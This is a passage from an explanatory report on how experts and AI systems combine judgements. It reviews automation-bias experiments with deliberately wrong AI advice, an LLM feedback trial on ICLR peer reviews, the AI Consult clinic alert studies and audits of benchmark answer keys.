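| A second person, without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| The AI | 21 | 13 | 8 |

This calculation is rough because the rates vary between datasets. On average, having a second person break ties was no more accurate than using the AI's answer for every disagreement. Its advantage over the AI alone is that a person has approved every final answer, which may matter for legal or ethical reasons.

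The drawback is that this takes a second person's time. The table below covers the four datasets in which doctors judged images or videos. The ranges in brackets are 95% uncertainty intervals for each gain.

| Task | Gain over AI advice, in points | Cases that need a second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 clinicians | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
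| Colon growths, 10 experienced doctors | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colon growths, 11 less experienced doctors | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

The method yields about one additional correct answer for every nine extra readings among experienced colonoscopy doctors, and one for every 20 or more among less experienced ones. The comparison also favours tie-breaking, because only that workflow includes a second person. A laboratory that can do extra readings should also test having a second expert, instead of the first, see the AI's advice and settle the disagreement.

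The method's results depend heavily on the skill of the second person, who breaks ties. In the six datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided them into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer broke ties, the method beat AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. When a low performer broke them, it did one to three points worse than advice. They therefore suggest having junior colleagues answer first and keeping senior experts for the disagreements.

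Most of the benefit also depends on the AI being right in most disagreements. In the earlier example of an expert and a model with 80% accuracy and independent errors, each is right in 16 of the 32 disagreements. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the average rates above apply, AI advice would raise the expert's accuracy to 82.2%. Tie-breaking would raise it to 82.9% but would require 32 extra readings. If the second expert were also right 80% of the time and made errors independently of the other two, tie-breaking would reach 89.6%. The difference arises because people and models tend to get the same questions wrong.

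### What hundreds of experiments show on average

The same pattern appears across very different tasks. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments in which people worked with generative AI, then extract and combine the results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and updates the same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

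Both analyses use *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

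On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. There is far more evidence for the benefit to people, because only 171 of the effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The estimate of that benefit may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can mean that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When outlying experiments are excluded, the difference between the combination and the better of the two alone shrinks to −0.20.

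When planning a workflow, whether the people or the AI are stronger matters more than the average effect of combining them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of the second case, in which people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. PULSE and the junior specialists also fit this pattern, in which a strong model raises weak experts' scores but the combination scores lower than the model alone.

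The type of task also matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found losses in decision tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. Reading a value from a chart or choosing between two interpretations is a decision, while writing a paragraph about what a figure suggests involves both deciding and creating content. The paper adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference from the better of the two. That might have been the start of an improvement, but the larger shortfall in *AutoAnalysis* doesn't suggest that newer models have solved the problem.

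Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, and a larger improvement over people alone when the AI gave explanations. The second finding seems to conflict with the skin-cancer data, but these analyses compare experiments that differ in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger improvement. Dividing the work would be easy to try with figures. For example, the model could locate the relevant panel and pair of bars, and the expert could read and interpret the values.

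Results in medicine alone are similar. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in studies that tested both. The three studies that measured time showed no overall saving.

### From diagnoses to figures

An expert can often check an answer about a figure more easily than a diagnosis. A junior specialist who has never met a rare disease may be unable to tell whether PULSE is right to suggest it. But if a model says that the blue bar in the kidney panel is at 30, a biologist can look at the bar. Experts should be better at telling right corrections from wrong ones when the evidence is on the page, and should accept more than 34% of the right ones. This is a conjecture, and it holds only if the expert looks at the figure again. It also applies less to questions about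 biological meaning, where a plausible interpretation is as hard to check as a diagnosis.

The experiments on images are closer to figure questions, but they test a narrow skill. Doctors looked at one lesion and chose between two labels, which resembles classifying a cell in a micrograph. They did not have to find the right panel among 14 or match colours to a legend. Those steps cause errors of inattention, which an expert can recognise once they are pointed out. A doctor who mistakes a harmless mole for a cancer may look again and see the same thing. Experts could therefore correct panel mix-ups more often than doctors corrected their lesion diagnoses. For questions that depend on judging a cell's appearance, the correction rate could be closer to the rate for lesions.

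With open answers, the expert and the model can also disagree and both be wrong. Acceptance rates from yes-or-no tasks do not measure how often an expert would respond to such a disagreement by finding the right value independently.

Tie-breaking would also need a new rule, because the second expert may give a third answer. If the answers are numbers, a laboratory could take the middle of the three. For example, if the first biologist reads 60 from the wrong panel, the model reads 31 and a second biologist reads 29, the middle value is 31, close to the true height of 30. If the answers are in prose, someone first has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. A model could make that comparison, but if it treats "raises" and "changes" as equivalent, the second expert will never see the disagreement.

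## Experiments with deliberately wrong AI feedback

A good model rarely misleads an expert, so experiments that let experts revise their answers after seeing the model's real answers contain few cases of this harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians could then revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a language model that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physician was right and CORA was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of those 48 (65%), but with so few cases the uncertainty interval is 51% to 78%.

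Researchers can collect more cases in which the AI wrongly contradicts an answer by planting errors, that is, by deliberately giving participants wrong advice. A model that wrongly contradicts 2% of answers produces 100 such cases in 5,000 answers. Planting errors in 30% of answers reduces the number of answers needed to about 330.

Most of these experiments were designed to study *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking it. In a verify-and-correct workflow, this bias can lead an expert to abandon a right answer that the verifier flags or keep a wrong one that it approves. Even an expert who resists a false alarm loses time on it.

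A verifier comments on an answer the expert has already written. But in many of the experiments, experts saw the AI's advice together with the case, so they had no first answer to change. Those experiments show how much wrong advice can influence an expert, but they may not show how often a verifier would lead an expert to abandon a correct answer.

### Wrong advice shown with the case

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

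| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate the damage from wrong advice. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so each gap combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that the first ten suggestions served to establish the system's credibility.

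People may follow wrong advice whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of its label.

Later in 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Jabbour and colleagues, reported a trial that added the missing baseline of performance without AI. In the trial, 457 clinicians judged the likely causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. They worked on two cases without AI, then on three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

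The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, while the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations did show that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

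More recent trials replaced the fixed prediction with advice from a language model that physicians could consult if they chose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

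The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unchanged advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the harm among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training helped, but the training did not prevent the harm.

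### Wrong advice shown after the answer

In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms and saw the AI's rating either before or after their own reading. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a right rating to match it in 33.9% of cases. The 33.9% is out of all cases where the wrong rating came second, including any the radiologists had already misread, so the share of right answers they abandoned was probably somewhat higher.

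Answering first therefore made little difference here, but six radiologists are too few to be conclusive. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a skin diagnosis study by Xu and colleagues (2026) with nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Participants, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

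The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but CORA's errors were real rather than planted. The physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where CORA contradicted it. This rate is close to Pesapane's, although CORA was wrong much less often than the altered mammogram ratings. It is higher than in the datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues, where people accepted 20% of wrong advice.

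Even so, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones, a correction rate of 51% and a loss rate of 4.4%. Those rates give a break-even accuracy of about 92%. The study had no group that reviewed its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections may have nothing to do with CORA. Some of the losses may also be unrelated to it, because in six of the 23 (those left after subtracting the 17 cases above), the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given.

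*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) found that whether the AI helped depended on the scoring rule. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a real model's estimate on screen. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But a laboratory may only need to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a DNA test, and the researchers set that threshold at 25%. By that standard, wrong AI estimates overturned 38 right judgements, while the AI corrected only 29 wrong ones.

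Those 38 cases are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates, not just of those where the AI was wrong, so the figure is not comparable with the 35% for CORA. Some experts would also have crossed the threshold without AI, because two weeks passed between the readings.

### Experience helps, but not reliably

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The difference was smaller in Pesapane's experiment. When radiologists saw a wrong rating after giving their own, the least experienced switched to it in 38.3% of cases and the most experienced in 28.3%. Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than practising physicians did, and that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

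*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the largest contrast. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

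One study had nine readers and the other had six, so a single cautious person could account for much of these differences. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also found that pathology experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

Roth and Bowen argue that graph reading depends on familiarity with the subject. If so, experience with the kind of figure being read may protect experts from wrong AI feedback more than seniority alone does.

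### Wrong answers that the AI confirms

Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on trust between clinicians and AI, uses the term *false confirmation* for cases where a clinician is wrong and a wrong AI agrees. Earlier research had largely ignored such cases. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) summarises Rosenbacke's experiment on the risk of repeated ear infections, in which false confirmation was common. Almost no physician revised a wrong answer that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

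Chanda and colleagues' data allow a similar count. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians still had 128 wrong answers. Subtraction gives the following breakdown.

| First answer | CORA's answer | What the physician did | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Did not adopt the right answer | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Ended with a wrong answer | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | Gave up the right answer | 17 |
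| Right | Right | Gave up the right answer | 6 |

When the expert and CORA were both wrong at the start, none of the 44 answers ended up right. CORA may have picked a different wrong option from the expert in some of these cases, so it falsely confirmed at most 44 answers. But false confirmations could be more than twice as common as right answers that experts changed to wrong ones because of CORA's bad advice.

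When a verifier approves a wrong answer, the expert may miss a correction they would have made without it. A before-and-after score cannot detect this harm, because the answer is wrong both times and counts as neither a correction nor a loss. Suppose a biologist gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and would fix three of them on an unaided second look. A weak verifier approves 14 of the 20, and the biologist doesn't look at those again. On average, about two of the three corrections never happen, yet the workflow's loss rate stays at zero. To measure the harm, researchers have to take wrong answers that the verifier would approve and compare how often experts correct them after seeing the approval with how often they correct them on an unaided second look.

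These experiments should also record experts' confidence, since an error may be harder to correct after the AI has confirmed it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the pathology experts were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own flawed one. The AI's estimate also had more weight in their final answer when it was close (0.60) than when it was further away (0.43). The weights are less convincing than the confidence ratings, because the influence of two nearly identical numbers is hard to separate.

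### Time spent on false alarms

The verifier in the earlier worked example raised 12 false alarms for every 100 answers by an expert with 80% accuracy. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, physicians took between 79 and 129 seconds to reconsider a difficult case. At that pace, an expert would need 16 to 26 minutes to reconsider the 12 answers. That may be acceptable for a paper's central figure but too slow for a database with thousands of routine readings.

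### Testing the remedies

Dratsch and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI systems should display their confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. This group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher (uncertainty interval 1.4 to 13.9).

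Other models gave the rating, so the result does not show that a verifier's own stated confidence would help. It supports having a second and third model rate each flag. The rating for each case may matter more than a general warning, although the trial tested the two together. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

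The evidence is mixed on whether highlighting the relevant region of an image helps. Highlighted X-rays did little for Jabbour's clinicians, and Dratsch's radiologists were misled even though they had a heatmap. In Pesapane's experiment, the rate at which radiologists abandoned a right rating fell from 33.9% to 17.2% when heatmaps were added to the AI feedback. But every radiologist read the mammograms first without AI, then with AI, and then with heatmaps, so practice may explain part of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

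A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a model, but the expert has to guess why. A verifier could instead name the panel, bar and value it read. If it confused the liver and kidney panels, the expert could see the mistake by checking the panel's title. That should make a wrong flag easier to reject than a wrong heatmap, but none of these experiments tested this.

Evidence that looks relevant can also make bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they thought none did. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a citation supportive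 because the answer had already convinced them.

Chanda and colleagues propose testing an explicit check before an expert revises an answer. The physicians in their study already had to judge every cited passage before revising, and they still abandoned 15 correct answers when a passage seemed to support CORA. It might be better to require experts to state what in the figure contradicts their first answer. A biologist who had read the kidney panel correctly would find no contradiction to report. No trial described here tested this rule, and it has a likely drawback. People already reject most of the correct advice that contradicts them, and they could reject more if they had to justify every change.

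A verifier could also give no verdict when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from its errors overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Experts could likewise take a missing flag as approval, so a verifier with low confidence should probably label the answer "not checked".

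### Rescaling planted errors to normal use

Planted errors make up 30% of the advice in the mammogram experiments and half of it in several of the trials with written cases. A useful verifier should be wrong less often, and the average harm shrinks accordingly. Jabbour's clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 with the biased one. If half of all predictions are biased, the average effect is a loss of 4.2 points. If only one in ten is, it becomes a gain of about 1.5 points:

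0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 ≈ 1.5

The same approach works for a verifier. A planted-error experiment is useful because it measures the share of wrong proposals that experts accept. The earlier formula for the loss rate under expert revision combines this share with the verifier's own error rate.

In the worked example, the verifier proposes a wrong answer for 6% of the questions the expert gets right. The table applies the formula to an expert who gets 80 of 100 questions right. It uses acceptance rates of 20%, from Berger and colleagues, and roughly 35%, from Pesapane and CORA.

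| Right answers for which the verifier proposes a wrong one | Lost if experts accept 20% | Lost if experts accept 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the mammogram experiments | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 6%, as in the worked example | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At the worked example's 6% error rate, the harm is a fifth of what it would be with errors planted in 30% of answers. A laboratory can replace this rate with its own by running the verifier on answers it knows are right.

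The calculation assumes that experts accept the same share of wrong proposals however rare those proposals are. They might accept more when the verifier has been right for weeks and they have stopped checking. Time pressure could also make each error larger. The pathology experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. Wrong AI estimates led them to abandon 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. A laboratory should therefore keep planting occasional errors after it adopts a verifier, and tell its experts so beforehand.

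## AI review of expert work in everyday use

Participants in the experiments above had agreed to spend time on the AI's output. In daily work, busy experts can ignore it, and often nobody has a reference answer to settle who was right. AI models have nevertheless begun to review expert work at a scientific conference, in primary care clinics and in maintaining benchmark answer keys.

### Feedback on peer reviews

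The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, received about 11,600 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned about four reviewers to each. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that commented on the reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could post private suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. It targeted vague criticism, questions the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

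The system used five copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two wrote suggestions independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated the review.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used the other 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. Most of the others received none because the system classified them as not needing it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison is not quite fair because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that received no feedback. Reviewers updated at least 22.4% of all selected reviews, so the effect was at least 13 percentage points.

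The evidence that the reviews improved is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, whereas most reviewers who received feedback changed nothing. The comparison also did not include revisions from the control group.

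Reviewers' scores for the papers hardly changed, and the average change was about the same in both groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

The system also did little verification. It rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings, because it had to quote the passage that showed the mistake. In one case, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The feedback pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The system received only the text of each paper, so it could not have checked how a reviewer had read a plot.

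Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 56.9% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the tool. More experienced reviewers revised less often (a rank correlation of −0.30), perhaps because they had less to fix or were less willing to take advice. Experience was the only one of several background factors that Chen and colleagues found to be significantly linked to revising, so the link could be a coincidence.

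Nineteen reviewers described their changes. The most common change was adding explanations or examples, followed by clarifying the wording and giving the paper's authors more concrete suggestions. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Some interviewees doubted that the extra detail helped anyone. One had asked the authors for another experiment and explained why, then received feedback that suggested asking why the authors hadn't done it.

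Better wording does not make an answer more accurate. Suppose the biologist who misread the invented figure had written only that the drug raises the protein level. ICLR-style feedback would be to add specifics, and the biologist might then write that the level rises by half, from 40 to 60 units, after 24 hours. A reader without the figure would probably prefer the second version, but it is still wrong because those values come from the liver panel. However, the added detail could help a colleague catch the error by looking up the two values and finding them in the wrong panel.

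The reviews had no reference answers, so the trial cannot show whether reviewers' criticisms became more accurate. It also cannot show how much of the 13-point effect came from the content of the feedback, because the control group received no message, and a reminder to reread the review might have prompted some of the same revisions.

### Alerts during clinic visits

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that comes much closer to a verify-and-correct workflow. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. As a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews each important part, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read, and the clinician must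 acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The clinician always makes the final decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

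*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts. For the others, the system recorded the alerts it would have shown but didn't display them. A panel of 108 physicians then checked a random sample of the records for errors, without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The study reports relative reductions in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, from which approximate error rates can be calculated.

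| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without alerts | Visits with an error, with alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These results come from the second phase of the study, after Penda had worked to get clinicians to respond to the alerts. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts did little better than those who couldn't. Penda then made the system faster, coached the clinicians who had it, and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in that group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower in the group with alerts in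 the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% lower afterwards. The 13% therefore measures the combined effect of alerts and coaching, compared with neither.

A green tick was weak evidence that a decision was right. The physicians found an error in 20.5% of diagnoses that the tool finally marked green, compared with 46.2% of those it finally marked red. For treatment, the rates were 33.6% and 68.1%. Clinicians who take a green tick as approval could leave many errors uncorrected, the same danger as when an AI confirms a wrong answer.

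Some of these errors are debatable, though, because physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. Their kappa for whether a diagnosis contained an error was only 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Random disagreement like this would make a real benefit harder to detect, but it would not create a false one.

A more serious possibility is that the ratings were biased. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490), which can make the same care look better. When GPT-4.1 rated the records, treatment errors fell by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the effect may be larger because the clinicians had written their notes with feedback from a similar model.

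Clinicians who received alerts may also have learned from them. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Clinicians with alerts seem to have begun avoiding some errors before any alert appeared. However, they knew the tool was running, and the study did not test how they performed once it was switched off.

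OpenAI made the model, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and writing. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI. The company had no role in the design or analysis of a later randomised trial, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for that trial, and two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

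*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The analysis covered 9,347 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it.

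After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

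The trial supports the earlier finding that records improve with AI Consult. Six Kenyan family physicians assessed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both diagnosis and treatment plan. The tool also added less time to visits than in the 2025 study. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study it lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without.

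The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial.

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 91.8%. Neutral: 4.0%. Somewhat or clearly not: 4.2% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 19.5%. Partly: 57.3%. Not at all: 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's decision about the advice justified? | Yes: 28.4%. No: 71.6% |

Clinicians seem to have ignored a lot of sound advice, as people did in the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled. One reason may be that the trial lacked the extra incentives Penda used in 2025.

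However, advice can be appropriate without exposing an error, so the 91.8% is not the share of alerts that caught a mistake. For example, a suggestion to measure a child's temperature again is safe and reasonable even if the first reading was right. Njeri told Michigan Public that about half of the recommendations are helpful and that the others are seldom wrong. The only alerts the panel reviewed were red ones, so its review does not give a detection rate or a false alarm rate either.

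In both studies, the comparison clinicians used the same record system without alerts. Nothing prompted them to reconsider their decisions, so neither study can separate the value of the AI's advice from the value of a second look. Both studies also used GPT-4o, and a stronger model might give better advice.

AI Consult receives only what the clinician writes down, so it cannot detect a symptom that the clinician overlooked. A verifier that receives the figure does not have this limitation, because it can compare the expert's answer with the evidence itself.

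### Auditing answer keys

Experts also write the answer keys that researchers use to score people and models. Two recent audits of such keys differed in how much influence they gave AI models.

*HLE-Verified* covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged whether each question, its answer and the answer's explanation were sound. Several models also tried to answer each question eight times, and the auditors compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then decided whether to accept each question. If a question's fault seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

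| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The 45.7% includes revisions that changed only the wording of a question or the explanation of a right answer, so it is not the share of wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, the auditors judged 38% of the answers to be wrong. They kept the questions they couldn't settle in the published set, with a label that gives the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

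The auditors compared models' scores on the original and revised versions of the same text-only questions. Scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Much of this rise may have occurred because the models had been right and the original answer key wrong. But models had also helped to identify suspect answers and propose new ones, which could have drawn the experts towards the models' answers, so the higher scores don't prove that the new key is right. Stronger evidence would come from experts who answered the questions without seeing the key or any model's output.

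LatchBio, a biology software company, had experts check SpatialBench, a set of 159 data analysis tasks about where genes are active within a tissue. *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that six experts, given only the tasks and the data, matched the answer key on 94 tasks (59%). Some failures came from haste, because the experts had to solve five or six tasks a day. In a second round, 28 experts tried the 65 failed tasks and ten that had passed. Each task went to a different expert than before. They matched the key on 21 of the 65 and eight of the ten. LatchBio kept the 115 tasks that at least one expert had matched and left the other 44 (28%) out of the verified set.

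Nobody determined who was right about those 44 tasks, so some may have sound keys. The ten repeated tasks, eight of which matched again, allow a rough estimate of how many. If an expert has an 80% chance of matching any sound key, the 94 matches in the first round imply about 118 sound tasks, 24 of which the first experts missed. The second round should have recovered about 19 of these, close to the actual 21, and left about five sound tasks among the 44. The true number could well be higher, because ten tasks is a very small sample and these were probably easier than average, having passed once already.

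In one of the mismatches, the automatic grader marked a competent expert wrong even though the expert's answer and the answer key supported the same conclusion. The task was to measure how closely the activity of two genes was linked in bone tissue. The expert found a correlation of 0.85 and the key gave 0.62, both of which supported the conclusion that the genes are strongly active together. LatchBio attributes the gap to different ways of preparing the data and considers the grader's tolerance too narrow.

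A match with the key doesn't prove that the key is right, because two experts can make the same mistake. Requiring a match also favours easy tasks. Models scored an average of 11.6 points higher on the verified tasks than on the full set, but some of that difference may come from dropping hard tasks whose keys were correct.

Neither audit measures how often answer keys to figure questions are wrong. SpatialBench tests data analysis, and the rescoring of Humanity's Last Exam left out questions with images. The closest evidence on figures is the expert check of M2-Verify described earlier, which found that experts agreed with 84.9% of the reference verdicts on medical claims and 79.2% of those on general science claims. The experts saw the verdicts while judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree.

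### What a faulty key does to a test of a verifier

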